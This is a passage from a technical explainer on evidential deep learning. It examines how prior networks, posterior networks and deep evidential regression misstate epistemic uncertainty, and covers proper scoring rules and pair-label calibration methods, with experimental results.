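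In their main comparison, the extra examples did not help on CIFAR-10. They scored each method by how often an unfamiliar image had higher mutual information than a familiar one. Prior networks scored between 73% and 80% on four sets of unfamiliar images. Belief matching, which uses the same loss for familiar examples but is not trained on unfamiliar ones, scored between 87% and 99%.

### Counts from a density estimate

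Posterior networks need no unfamiliar examples, because they build the missing count into the output layer. The network first reduces an input x to a short vector of features z = f(x). A *normalising flow*, a model that estimates probability densities by reshaping a simple distribution step by step, then estimates how densely the training examples of each class fill the space around z. The parameters are

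$$\alpha_k(x)=1+N\,\hat p(k)\,\hat p(z\mid k),$$

where N is the number of training examples and $\hat p(k)$ the share that belongs to class k. The evidence for a class is thus the number of its training examples times their estimated density at z.

Among the remedies this comes closest to supplying a real count, as the two coins from the previous section show, one with 1,000 tosses and the other with ten, half of them heads. Let z simply identify the coin, and use frequencies in place of densities. Of the 505 heads in the data, five came from the second coin, so its evidence for heads is

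$$1{,}010\cdot\frac{505}{1{,}010}\cdot\frac{5}{505}=5 .$$

The same holds for tails. The first coin gets Dir(501, 501) and the second gets Dir(6, 6), which are the exact Bayesian posteriors. For continuous features, the evidence integrated over the whole feature space equals N, so the network cannot assign more total evidence than it has training examples. Far from all training features, the density falls towards zero and the Dirichlet becomes flat, without anyone having to specify what an unfamiliar input looks like.

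For photographs, the formula counts examples per unit of volume in feature space, and the network learns the features. If it halves every distance in a six-dimensional feature space, the densities rise by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, and so does the evidence for every training image, even though the images and their number have not changed. The expected cross-entropy rewards this contraction, so training again pushes the Dirichlet distribution towards a point mass, this time by contracting the features.

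Posterior networks therefore also use an entropy penalty, which brings back its fixed optimum, a total evidence of 1/λ at every familiar input. A flexible network can reach this optimum by spreading its features evenly over a region of volume λN, because the density there is 1/(λN) and multiplying by N leaves 1/λ. With twice as much data, it would fill twice the volume and give the same evidence. A kind of image that is ten times as common would take up ten times the space, so the evidence would not reflect the difference in counts. The evidence can reflect the number of training examples only to the extent that something other than this loss fixes the features. In experiments, Shen and colleagues found that as the training set grew, the mutual information of these and related evidential methods stayed almost constant while accuracy rose.

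*Natural posterior networks*, a later design by Charpentier and colleagues, use one flow for all classes instead of one per class. The flow's density estimate sets the total evidence n(x), and an ordinary classifier divides this total among the classes, so that $\alpha_k=1+n(x)\,\hat p_k(x)$. The total still comes from a density in feature space, so the choice of features matters just as much.

Density estimates and training on unfamiliar examples both work well on simple data. Shen and colleagues trained several methods on 1,000 points from three round clusters in the plane. Prior networks, posterior networks and natural posterior networks could distinguish the clusters from the empty space around them, but belief matching, which uses neither density estimates nor unfamiliar examples, could not.

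The advantage largely vanished on photographs. Shen and colleagues suspected that density estimation becomes unreliable even at moderate dimension, so they trained a posterior network with only two features on images, which let them plot the result. The flow correctly assigned high uncertainty to regions without training features, but the network mapped unfamiliar images into the same regions as familiar ones, a failure known as *feature collapse*. The test therefore shows a weakness in the features at the lowest practical dimension and provides little evidence about density estimation in higher ones. A classifier needs only the features that separate its own classes, and nothing in the loss makes it preserve those that would distinguish unfamiliar images.

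Their larger tests do not settle the effect of dimension either. With six features on CIFAR-10, posterior networks scored between 86% and 97% by mutual information, slightly below belief matching on all four sets of unfamiliar images. With twelve features on CIFAR-100, they fell to between 58% and 76%. Belief matching, which estimates no density, also fell, to between 65% and 75%, so the added dimensions may not explain the drop. By differential entropy, posterior networks scored higher than belief matching on three of the four CIFAR-100 comparisons.

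Natural posterior networks did much worse on CIFAR-10. When uncertainty was measured by mutual information, an unfamiliar image scored higher than a familiar one only 15% to 26% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Mutual information depends mostly on the total evidence, so the flow had probably assigned higher densities to the unfamiliar images than to the familiar ones. With differential entropy, which also depends on the mean prediction, the figure rose to between 55% and 70%.

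## Does the same failure appear in regression?

Regression predicts a number instead of a class, such as the distance to an object in a photograph. Minimising the expected loss makes epistemic uncertainty vanish here too, as in classification. The best-known evidential method for regression uses a different loss, which determines the total spread of a prediction but not how much of it is epistemic. A penalty determines that share, and at its optimum the whole spread is classed as epistemic, however much data there is.

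### Four outputs for one number

A regression network can express noise by predicting the mean μ and variance σ² of a Gaussian. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, put a second-order distribution over both. Their network outputs four numbers, γ, ν, α and β, which define a *normal-inverse-gamma* distribution:

$$\sigma^2\sim\text{InvGamma}(\alpha,\beta),\qquad \mu\mid\sigma^2\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\gamma,\frac{\sigma^2}{\nu}\right).$$

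The inverse-gamma distribution covers positive numbers, with β setting its scale and α its concentration. The prediction is γ, and ν controls how closely μ clusters around it. (This ν has nothing to do with the target evidence of prior networks.) As with a Dirichlet, the parameters can be interpreted as counts: ν imagined observations support the mean and 2α support the variance. For α above 1, the two uncertainties are

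$$\underbrace{\mathbb E[\sigma^2]=\frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}}_{\text{aleatoric}},\qquad \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)=\frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}}_{\text{epistemic}} .$$

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the average of ν measurements has 1/ν of the variance of a single one.

Amini and colleagues compute the loss by averaging the Gaussian density over all values of μ and σ² and then taking the negative logarithm. This is the regression counterpart of the log loss of the mean. The averaged density is a *Student t distribution*, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. It has centre γ, 2α degrees of freedom (fewer means heavier tails) and squared width β(1+ν)/(να).

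### A ridge of equally good answers

A Student t distribution has only three parameters, and the network has four outputs. The outputs ν and β affect the loss only through the combination

$$q=\frac{\beta(1+\nu)}{\nu}.$$

If γ, α and q stay fixed, ν can take any positive value, provided that β = qν/(1+ν). The uncertainties are then

$$\text{aleatoric}=\frac{q\,\nu}{(1+\nu)(\alpha-1)},\qquad \text{epistemic}=\frac{q}{(1+\nu)(\alpha-1)} .$$

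The aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties always add up to q/(α−1), but ν determines the proportion of each. The table shows four points on one such ridge, with α = 2 and q = 2.

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

All four rows assign the same probability density to every possible observation, so no amount of data can distinguish them. Theorem 3.2 of Jürgens and colleagues covers this case. The fourth output does at least add some flexibility in regression, because Student t distributions include the Gaussian as a limit, whereas the mean of a Dirichlet is just another set of class probabilities.

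Log-likelihood is the same everywhere on a ridge, so a good score is no evidence that a model has correctly split aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This limits what we can conclude from the benchmarks of Amini and colleagues, whose method matched or beat ensembles and dropout on log-likelihood on nine standard datasets, at roughly a third of the computing time per prediction.

### Where the penalty leads

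Amini and colleagues first considered a KL penalty like the one used in classification. The KL divergence from a normal-inverse-gamma distribution with zero evidence is undefined, however, and when they allowed the prior a tiny amount of evidence instead, the results depended heavily on how tiny it was. They settled on a penalty that grows with both the error and the evidence:

$$\lambda\,|y-\gamma|\,(2\nu+\alpha).$$

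Along a ridge, only the 2ν in this expression changes, so a smaller ν always makes the expression smaller. The total loss therefore keeps falling as ν goes to zero and β shrinks with it. The aleatoric variance vanishes and the epistemic variance rises to q/(α−1), which is the entire spread. In the table, the penalty pushes the solution upwards, past the top row.

This is the opposite of the collapse in classification. After a million readings of a noisy thermometer at a constant temperature, the average reading is almost perfectly known and the scatter is nearly all aleatoric, yet minimising the loss pushes the model to label all of it epistemic. Any positive λ has this effect, because the likelihood is constant along the ridge.

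The likelihood does oppose the penalty on α. With Gaussian noise, the fit improves as α grows and the Student t approaches a Gaussian, but the penalty also grows with α. For a noise standard deviation of 3 and λ = 0.01, the two balance at α ≈ 1.9, regardless of the number of observations. The balance also depends on the units of measurement, because switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the penalty by 100 but only adds a constant to the log-likelihood loss.

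### Why the method works anyway

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, 2022) pointed out that sending ν to zero, independently of the data, can lower the penalised loss. They then asked why the method still gives sensible-looking results. They repeated an experiment of Amini and colleagues 50 times with different starting weights, training a small network for 500 epochs on 1,000 points from y = x³ plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation 3. All the training inputs were between −4 and 4. As in the original experiment, the epistemic uncertainty was low in this range and grew outside it.

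The estimated aleatoric standard deviation peaked at about 0.7, although the true value was 3 everywhere. The width of the Student t was close to 3, but α settled near 2, roughly as the balance above predicts. These values imply ν ≈ 0.03 at the peak, so training had already moved the network far towards the end of the ridge, and epistemic uncertainty made up about 97% of the predicted variance.

Meinert and colleagues attribute the useful part of the signal to how fast the network fits the data. The penalty's gradient with respect to ν is proportional to the error |y−γ|, so ν falls fastest where the network is slow to fit. As the fit improves, the gradient weakens, so the errors of the first few epochs largely determine how small ν becomes. The epistemic uncertainty therefore reflects where the network fitted the data poorly early in training. In this experiment, x³ is steepest at the ends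 of the training range, which probably helps explain why the uncertainty keeps growing beyond them.

The Student t likelihood also keeps ν from falling too fast. While errors are large, a wider distribution gives a higher likelihood, and lowering ν widens it. Once the errors shrink, a narrower distribution gives a higher likelihood, which counteracts any further drop in ν. The optimiser then must follow the ridge, where the remaining gradient is small. When Meinert and colleagues added a similar penalty to a likelihood that does not contain ν, nothing slowed the fall, and ν quickly reached zero to within machine precision.

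They propose using the width of the Student t as the aleatoric uncertainty and 1/√ν as the epistemic uncertainty. The width is at least identifiable, since it is constant along a ridge. They also suggest dividing the error in the penalty by this width, so that noise alone does not raise the epistemic uncertainty. They tested this on a flat signal with one narrow spike, where the noise was ten times larger on the right of the spike than on the left. The original penalty produced lopsided epistemic uncertainty around the spike. A modified loss, which rescales the error and replaces the Student t with a Gaussian, made it symmetric, though results varied between runs. Rescaling does not remove the ridge, because the rescaled error is also constant along it and a smaller ν still gives a smaller penalty.

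On a larger task, estimating depth from photographs of rooms, the original epistemic uncertainty was almost the same as the width of the Student t. The formulas explain this: the ratio of the epistemic variance to the squared width is

$$\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha-1)(1+\nu)},$$

which is nearly constant when ν is small and α varies little. The proposed 1/√ν was less helpful for finding errors. Meinert and colleagues also trained an ordinary Gaussian network with no second-order distribution. With longer training, its predicted standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating familiar images from unfamiliar ones. So at least some of the success on this task may come from a quantity that any network with a variance output can supply.

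They conclude that deep evidential regression is a heuristic whose uncertainty estimates are meaningful only relative to one another. They still consider it valuable where a human takes over the decision when uncertainty is high, because the exact value then matters less and the method can be trained without out-of-distribution examples.

### The expected loss collapses again

Taking the logarithm before averaging, as the expected cross-entropy does, gives

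$$\mathbb E[-\ln\mathcal N(y;\mu,\sigma^2)]=\frac12\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}(y-\gamma)^2+\frac1\nu+\ln\beta-\psi(\alpha)+\ln 2\pi\right).$$

This loss has no ridge. The output ν appears only in the term 1/ν, so raising it always helps, and the epistemic variance goes to zero. The same happens to the uncertainty about σ². If s² is the average squared error, the best β is αs², and the part of the loss that still depends on α and ν is approximately

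$$\frac{1}{2\nu}+\frac{1}{4\alpha}.$$

Both terms vanish only in the limit of a point mass. As with the coin, the number of observations plays no part.

An entropy penalty again stops the collapse at a width chosen in advance. The derivation that gave Dir(1 + η/λ) for classification gives

$$\nu=\frac1\lambda,\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{2\lambda}-\frac32,\qquad \beta=\frac{s^2}{2\lambda}$$

here, for λ below 1/3. As in classification, this is the Bayesian posterior after 1/λ observations, here starting from a flat prior over μ and σ², whatever the size of the dataset. Natural posterior networks, which Ulmer and colleagues describe as extending to regression, combine this expected loss with an entropy term.

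When the entropy penalty is added to the averaged likelihood, the entropy alone determines the optimum along the ridge, because the likelihood is constant there. The optimum is ν = 2 for every dataset and every positive λ, which makes one third of the variance epistemic. This fraction is a matter of convention, because differential entropy depends on how the noise is parameterised. If the second-order distribution covers the standard deviation σ instead of the variance σ², the optimum moves to ν = 1 and the epistemic share rises to one half.

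Jürgens and colleagues trained networks with the expected loss and with the averaged likelihood on the same cubic function, using 100, 500 and 1,000 points. The mean predictions were good in all cases. With the expected loss, the distribution of μ became very narrow, and ν kept increasing in 40 longer runs of up to 10,000 epochs, but the distribution of σ² had not yet collapsed. With the averaged likelihood, the parameters varied widely between runs that differed only in their starting weights. An entropy penalty with λ = 0.01 did not make the uncertainty match how much an ordinary network's predictions change when it is trained on fresh datasets.

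### Attempts to fix the split

Several recent methods tie the two evidence counts together. *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) sets ν = 2α in a network that predicts how likely a particle collision is to produce a given outcome. *HERE* (2026), a system that chooses camera views for mapping a scene, uses the same rule. In the physics study, the constraint and the original penalty were about equally accurate on clean data. When noise was added to the training values in a narrow range of energies, the penalised version did significantly worse. The ridge is a likely reason, since the penalty removes aleatoric variance fastest where errors are large.

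The constraint makes the split unique, but the epistemic share then depends on the shape of the noise. The likelihood determines α from how heavy the tails are, and the constraint then gives ν. If the noise truly has a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, the best fit is α = 2 and ν = 4, so a fifth of the variance stays epistemic even with unlimited data. *ELECTRIC* (2026), a method for reconstructing medical scans, describes a more Bayesian version in which the network predicts an increment of evidence and the standard updating rule converts it into the four parameters. However, the network still outputs the count, and the updating rule doesn't make it match the data.

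A full prior can also select a point on the ridge. Wang (2026), in *Theoretical Study on the Evidential Learning-based Variational Autoencoder*, analyses a KL penalty towards a complete normal-inverse-gamma prior, for a network that uses this distribution internally. For given γ, α and q, the penalty selects exactly one ν, which depends on the prior but not on the penalty's weight. Take a prior with γ = 0, ν = 1, α = 2 and β = 1, and a prediction with α = 2 and q = 2. If the predicted value is 0, Wang's formula gives ν = 1 and an epistemic variance of 1. If it is 3, ν rises to 8.4 and the epistemic variance falls to 0.21, simply because the prediction lies further from the prior mean. Wang concludes that the ratio of the two uncertainties carries no information beyond the other three parameters and the prior.

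The remaining option is to measure one of the two parts separately. Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, does this for computed tomography (CT), where the physics of the measurement noise is known. A network first learns γ, α and q from the averaged likelihood alone. With its weights frozen, it then reconstructs the same object many times from scans with fresh simulated noise, and the variance of these reconstructions serves as the aleatoric variance u. A further output layer learns to predict u from a single scan. If V = q/(α−1) is the total variance, the missing parameters follow by algebra:

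$$\nu=\frac{u}{V-u},\qquad \beta=(\alpha-1)\,u .$$

On 30 simulated test objects at five radiation doses, the predicted u ranked pixels in much the same order as 400 repeated scans did, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.95. In about 99% of pixels, u was smaller than V, as the formula requires. The images were only 32 pixels wide, the experiment ran once, and there was no true value to compare the epistemic part with.

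There is also reason to doubt that the remainder V − u is epistemic. Suppose the true brightness of a pixel varies between objects with variance 1, and a scan adds noise of variance 1. With unlimited training data, the best estimate is half the measured value. This estimate has an average squared error of 0.5, but its variance across repeated scans of one object is only 0.25. The method would label the other 0.25 epistemic, although more training data could not reduce it.

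*Conformal prediction* adjusts prediction intervals on held-out data until they contain the true value at the intended rate, without separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. *ConfEviSurrogate* (Duan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies it to evidential regression for scientific simulations. This can correct the total width of the intervals, but every point on a ridge has the same predictive distribution before the correction, so the correction cannot show how much of the width comes from epistemic uncertainty.

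## Can any loss on observed labels reward an honest statement of ignorance?

The losses in the previous sections all misstate epistemic uncertainty, in different ways. No loss that compares a second-order distribution with one observed label at a time can avoid this, and the proof takes two lines of algebra. The proof does not apply to datasets with several independent labels per input. But the uncertainty that these datasets make measurable is variation among inputs that the model treats alike, not ignorance due to a small sample.

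### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability of rain is 0.7 and has to report a probability q. Under the log loss, the forecaster expects a loss of −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is 0.611 for the honest report, 0.693 for q = 0.5 and 0.765 for q = 0.9. Under the absolute error, which is 1 − q if it rains and q if it stays dry, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q. This is lowest at q = 1, so the forecaster has a reason to exaggerate.

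A loss is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a lower expected loss than the forecaster's true belief. It is *strictly proper* if every other report has a higher one. Someone who believes p and reports q under the log loss expects

$$-\sum_k p_k\ln q_k=H(p)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

and the KL divergence is zero only at q = p, so the log loss is strictly proper. So is the squared error.

This is why ordinary classifiers can learn probabilities from labels. With enough data, the average training loss at x approaches the expected loss under the label distribution η(x). The prediction that minimises this expected loss is η(x), although we never observe it.

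Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask for the same property one level up. The learner now has a second-order belief Q, reports a second-order distribution R, and incurs a loss L(R, y) when label y appears. The learner's expected loss is

$$\mathcal S(R,Q)=\mathbb E_{p\sim Q}\Big[\sum_y p_y\,L(R,y)\Big].$$

A strictly proper second-order loss would make R = Q the only best report for every belief Q.

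### Two beliefs that earn the same from every report

The loss L(R, y) does not depend on p, so averaging over p affects only the factor $p_y$:

$$\mathcal S(R,Q)=\sum_y \mathbb E_{Q}[p_y]\,L(R,y).$$

The expected loss depends only on the mean of the learner's belief Q. Two learners with different beliefs but the same mean therefore expect the same loss from every report, so the same reports are best for both. If one learner's honest report were its only best report, the other would expect a lower loss from giving that report than from stating its own belief.

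A learner who knows nothing about a coin might believe Beta(1, 1), while one who has studied it at length might believe Beta(100, 100). Both would give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. The table shows the loss either learner would expect from each of three possible reports.

| Report | Expected cross-entropy | Expected cross-entropy with entropy penalty, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
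| Beta(6, 6) | 0.737 | 0.793 |
| Beta(100, 100) | 0.696 | 0.888 |

Without a penalty, both learners do best to report Beta(100, 100) or something narrower. With the penalty, the best report for both is Beta(6, 6), which overstates what the first learner knows and understates what the second knows. Changing λ changes the best report, but it remains the same for both learners.

The argument also applies to regression, with the predictive distribution in place of the mean. The four points on the ridge in the previous section have the same Student t predictive distribution. Learners with those four beliefs would therefore expect the same loss from any given report, even though the epistemic share of their variance ranges from 1% to 90%.

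In their earlier paper, Bengs and colleagues trace the difficulty to the kind of data available. Labels are drawn from η(x), so they are evidence about η(x). Evidence about Q would similarly be a sample of probability vectors drawn from Q, but no such sample can exist because η(x) is a single fixed vector. They suggest that learning at the epistemic level therefore has to be Bayesian and needs a prior. Bayes' rule calculates the posterior from a prior that someone has supplied, so it does not have to reward honesty.

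### The published theorem

The 2023 theorem is a stronger claim than the equal-means argument because it rules out certain losses being proper, even in the weak sense that allows ties. For classification, it applies to losses that meet either of two conditions.

One is a *dominance* condition, which holds if some report R′ has a lower loss than another report R on a label y, even though R′ gives y a lower mean probability. An additional inequality limits how much worse R′ may do on the other labels. With two classes, the conditions together mean R′ has a lower loss than R whichever label appears, so a learner who believes R should never report R.

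Bengs and colleagues place losses with a penalty towards the flat distribution here, including those of Sensoy and colleagues and of Charpentier and colleagues. The expected cross-entropy without a penalty also belongs here. Beta(100, 100) has a lower loss than Beta(1, 1) on both heads and tails, and still does if we tilt it slightly towards one side. A companion theorem for regression covers the loss of Amini and colleagues. The penalty in that loss grows with ν, so a learner who is certain of the mean and reports an infinite ν incurs an infinite loss unless the observation equals the mean.

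The other condition is that the loss is almost continuous in the report, and is lower exactly when the report gives the observed label a higher mean probability. Taken literally, this means the loss must depend only on the report's mean, as plug-in losses do. The theorem is then false as stated. With two classes, the squared error of the mean, $(1-\hat p_y)^2$, meets the condition, and it is proper because no report has a lower expected loss than an honest one. The proof needs a belief whose mean probability $m$ for one class is below a certain bound. But the bound depends on the belief, and for this loss it equals $m/2$, so no such belief exists.

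Replacing "proper" with "strictly proper" makes the theorem correct, and the equal-means argument proves that version for every loss on single labels. The counterexample does not help evidential learning, because the squared error of the mean, like other plug-in losses, does not determine the spread.

### Learning from a target instead of labels

Shen and colleagues reply that the negative result has limited reach because it concerns losses on labels. If someone already has a suitable second-order distribution T for an input, a network can learn to match it by minimising KL(T‖R). Up to a constant, this equals

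$$\mathbb E_{p\sim T}[-\ln R(p)],$$

which is the log loss applied to probability vectors drawn from T instead of to labels. It is strictly proper, and it easily separates the two beliefs about the coin. If T is Beta(1, 1), reporting Beta(1, 1) gives a loss of 0 and reporting Beta(100, 100) gives 58.3. If T is Beta(100, 100), the same reports give 0 and −1.9, so the honest report wins both times. (The log loss of a density can be negative.)

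The reply is correct, but it shifts the problem to the choice of T. Shen and colleagues recommend a form of distillation, in which T comes from the varying predictions of several trained models. The network then reproduces the variation in their predictions, so that variation must itself be a sound measure of ignorance.

Shen and colleagues also note that the standard evidential losses minimise a KL divergence to a target, and they take this as further evidence that the negative result applies narrowly. This inference is less convincing, because the target, $\mathrm{Dir}(1+e_y/\lambda)$, depends on the observed label $y$. The loss is therefore still a function of the report and one label, and the equal-means argument applies to it.

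### What a second label reveals

The equal-means argument also fails when every input has two independent labels, because the expected loss can then depend on second moments of the belief, such as $\mathbb E[p_y p_z]$. For example, if a coin's probability of heads p has mean 1/2 under the belief, two tosses agree with probability 1/2 + 2 Var(p), which is 0.667 under Beta(1, 1) and 0.502 under Beta(100, 100).

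*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A classifier predicts from an X-ray whether a bone needs a cast, and it outputs 50% for a large group of scans. Every scan in the group may be ambiguous, with doctors evenly split on each, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not, with the classifier unable to tell them apart. If one doctor labels each scan, half the labels are "yes" in either case. If two doctors label each scan, they disagree on half of the ambiguous scans but never on the clear ones.

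Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turn this idea into a training method. Their network predicts both labels at once, and the loss is the ordinary log loss with one class for each possible pair. Because the log loss is strictly proper, the best policy is to report honest probabilities for the pairs. The covariances of the class probabilities then follow from

$$\mathrm{Cov}(p_y,p_z)=P(y,z)-P(y)\,P(z).$$

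The title refers to a student who peeks at someone else's answer. A network that already knows the label distribution gains nothing from seeing one expert's label before it predicts another's. If seeing a label y changes the prediction, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_y)=P(y)\,\big[P(y\mid y)-P(y)\big],$$

where P(y | y) is the probability that the second label is y, given that the first one was. For the ambiguous X-rays, one "yes" leaves the probability of another at 0.5, so the variance is 0. For the mixture of clear cases, one "yes" raises it to 1, and the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

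The result depends on *calibration*, meaning that among inputs with the same prediction, each pair of labels occurs as often as predicted. Johnson and colleagues prove that the covariance computed from a calibrated pair model equals the covariance of the true label distributions within such a group. For at least 95% of the inputs with a predicted variance V, the true probability of the class lies within $\sqrt{V/0.05}$ of the prediction. When V = 0.001, this interval is ±0.14, which is wide, but it requires no assumption about the shape of the distribution. With two classes, a held-out set of paired labels can correct the intervals of a badly calibrated network.

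### Tests of pair prediction

In CIFAR-10H, at least 50 people labelled each of the 10,000 test photographs from CIFAR-10, so the share of people choosing each class can stand in for η(x). Johnson and colleagues trained several methods on two randomly chosen labels per image. They compared each method's predicted variance with the squared difference between its predicted probabilities and these shares. In a harder version of the task, they added classes and scrambled the centre of each image.

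| Method | Predicted variance | Actual squared error | Predicted variance, harder task | Actual squared error, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair prediction (better of two versions) | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Ensemble of 8 networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential classifier of 2018 | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The ensemble predicted the class probabilities about as well as the pair model, but its variance stayed at 0.014 while its error nearly tripled. On the easier task, the evidential classifier's variance was similar to the pair model's, but its class probabilities were far worse, so its row reflects poor predictions as well as poor uncertainty estimates. In a separate toy problem with one input and a large training set, the evidential classifier made the opposite error, giving high uncertainty where it fitted the data well.

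The comparison favours pair prediction because a calibrated pair model estimates the squared error itself, while an ensemble's variance measures how much the predictions change between training runs. Eight networks that all miss the same pattern will make similar predictions, so their variance won't reflect the error they share.

The same method works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model on true statements about digits of π, for example about whether a digit is even or how its name is spelled. They showed it early digits more often than late ones. For a statement y, they define confidence as P(y)/P(y | y). If the model is calibrated, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average confidence.

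The model had not learned digit 2,506. It assigned a confidence of 0.53 to the claim that the digit is even and 0.09 to a claim that its name is spelled "seven", which are close to the probabilities that such claims are true of a random digit. Across 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below the limit. But calibration over whole sentences is difficult, and a few malformed statements received confidences of around 10,000, although the maximum should be 1.

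### From two labels to many

Two labels per input determine the mean and covariance of the true label distribution η(x) across a group of inputs, but not the full distribution of η(x). Ahdritz and colleagues extend this to k labels per input, which determine the first k moments. They call a predictor *higher-order calibrated* if each second-order prediction it makes equals the actual distribution of η(x) across the inputs that receive that prediction.

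This gives the usual uncertainty scores a definite meaning. The mean entropy of the prediction equals the average entropy of η(x) in the group, which is the true aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information equals the average KL divergence of the individual label distributions from their mean. In a two-class problem, two labels per input are enough if aleatoric uncertainty is measured by 4p(1 − p), which is twice the rate at which the two labels disagree, but more labels are needed if it is measured by Shannon entropy.

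Their simplest procedure starts with an ordinary trained classifier and leaves its weights unchanged. It groups held-out inputs by their predicted probabilities and gathers k labels for each input. With k = 3, an image that two people call a cat and one calls a dog contributes the vector (2/3, 1/3). Together, the vectors in a group form the second-order prediction for the whole group.

Ahdritz and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H, sorting the images into 100 groups by predicted class and its probability. They measured error as the gap between the estimated aleatoric uncertainty and the average entropy of people's labels. The error was 0.501 with one label per image, 0.307 with two, 0.088 with ten and 0.026 with fifty. An ensemble of eight networks had an error of 0.308, about the same as with two labels. On a collection of faces that ten people had labelled by emotion, the error fell from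 0.615 with one label to 0.349 with two and 0.041 with ten.

Estimates from few labels are poor because they make inputs look less ambiguous than they are. Two tosses of a fair coin give one head and one tail only half the time, so the average entropy of the observed frequencies is 0.35 instead of 0.69. The procedure then counts the missing 0.35 as epistemic uncertainty. The tests also favour large k because the reference entropy comes from a limited number of labels, at least 50 for each photograph and ten for each face, so it understates the ambiguity about as much as an estimate from that many labels does.

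The images with the largest share of epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects at unusual angles or in tight crops, which people recognised easily. Those with mostly aleatoric uncertainty tended to be poor-quality pictures that people disagreed about. Someone improving the classifier could use this difference to decide which images to collect more of.

Collecting many labels per input is expensive, and the guarantees become harder to meet as k grows. With ten classes, there are 55 possible sets of two labels but 92,378 sets of ten, and the general guarantee requires roughly proportionally more held-out inputs for each group. In some fields a second label can never be collected because, as Ahdritz and colleagues note of a patient's health outcome, the event occurs only once.

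### Variation among inputs is a different kind of ignorance

In both papers, epistemic uncertainty means how much η(x) varies among inputs that the model does not distinguish. A small sample creates another kind of ignorance, which these methods can miss entirely. Suppose the only data are two tosses of one coin, both heads. A flexible pair model would predict two heads with certainty, which implies a mean of 1 and a variance of 0. Bayes' rule with a flat prior gives Beta(3, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.19. The guarantees for pair models assume calibration, which nobody can establish from a single pair.

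More data do not necessarily reduce the variance either. If the X-ray classifier cannot tell the clear cases apart, a million pairs of opinions will only make the estimate of the variance, 0.25, more precise. The variance falls when the model learns to make finer distinctions, and additional labels may or may not be enough for that. The distribution therefore need not shrink to a point mass as the data grow, but here the remaining spread reflects real differences between cases the model cannot distinguish.

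The two kinds of ignorance overlap when too little training leaves a model unable to tell inputs apart. The language model had rarely seen the late digits of π, so it treated many of them alike, and this showed in the pairs.

What counts as epistemic also depends on how researchers collect the pairs. Johnson and colleagues trained another model to imitate experts in a game where the player may take a shortcut across a frozen lake with one unsafe patch. The experts always knew where the patch was, but the model could see it only half the time. Both expert paths in a training pair avoided the same patch, so uncertainty about a hidden patch counted as epistemic, even though more training could not have revealed its location. When the patch was hidden, the model had low confidence in every path across the lake, and a filter based on that confidence kept only paths around the lake. If the two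 paths in each pair had come from games with independently placed patches, the same uncertainty would have counted as aleatoric, and the filter would have let the model cross.

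## How close are the predicted uncertainties to what they should represent?

The results so far mostly concern optima, which a real network may never reach, so its uncertainty could still be reasonable in practice. Jürgens and colleagues tested this by measuring how much an ordinary network's predictions vary between training sets and comparing evidential predictions with that spread. Shen and colleagues checked whether evidential uncertainty falls as the training set grows. Evidential networks did badly on both tests. The correct uncertainty is less clear, because each test leaves out part of what people mean by epistemic uncertainty.

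### Retraining on fresh data

Suppose we could draw as many training sets of size N as we liked. We could train an ordinary classifier on each and record the class probabilities it predicts for an input x. Jürgens and colleagues call the distribution of these predictions the *reference distribution*:

$$q_N(p\mid x)=\text{distribution of }\hat p_D(x)\text{ over random training sets }D\text{ of size }N .$$

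If the predictions vary widely, a single training set of that size gives an unreliable estimate of the true probabilities at x. An evidential network is trained on only one such set, but its second-order distribution should ideally be close to $q_N$.

For a coin, an ordinary classifier predicts the observed frequency of heads. The reference distribution is the distribution of that frequency over repeated runs of N tosses, with standard deviation $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)/N}$, where η is the probability of heads. The table compares three standard deviations for a fair coin. The Bayesian and evidential values are for equal numbers of heads and tails, and the evidential value is taken at the optimum of the expected cross-entropy with an entropy penalty of λ = 0.01.

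| Tosses | Reference distribution | Bayesian posterior, flat prior | Evidential optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 | 0.139 | 0.049 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 1,000 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.049 |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 0.049 |

The evidential optimum is too narrow for 10 tosses and too wide for 1,000. Its width is right for 100 tosses only because 100 happens to equal 1/λ.

### The classification test

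Jürgens and colleagues ran the comparison on their noisy two-class problem, with θ(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx) as the probability of one class. The training inputs again lay between 0 and 0.5, but the test inputs ranged from 0 to 1, so half of that range contained no training data. For each of N = 100, 500 and 1,000, they drew 100 training sets and trained an ordinary network on each set. The evidential networks had the same hidden layers and optimiser, but had two outputs instead of one, for the two parameters of a Beta distribution.

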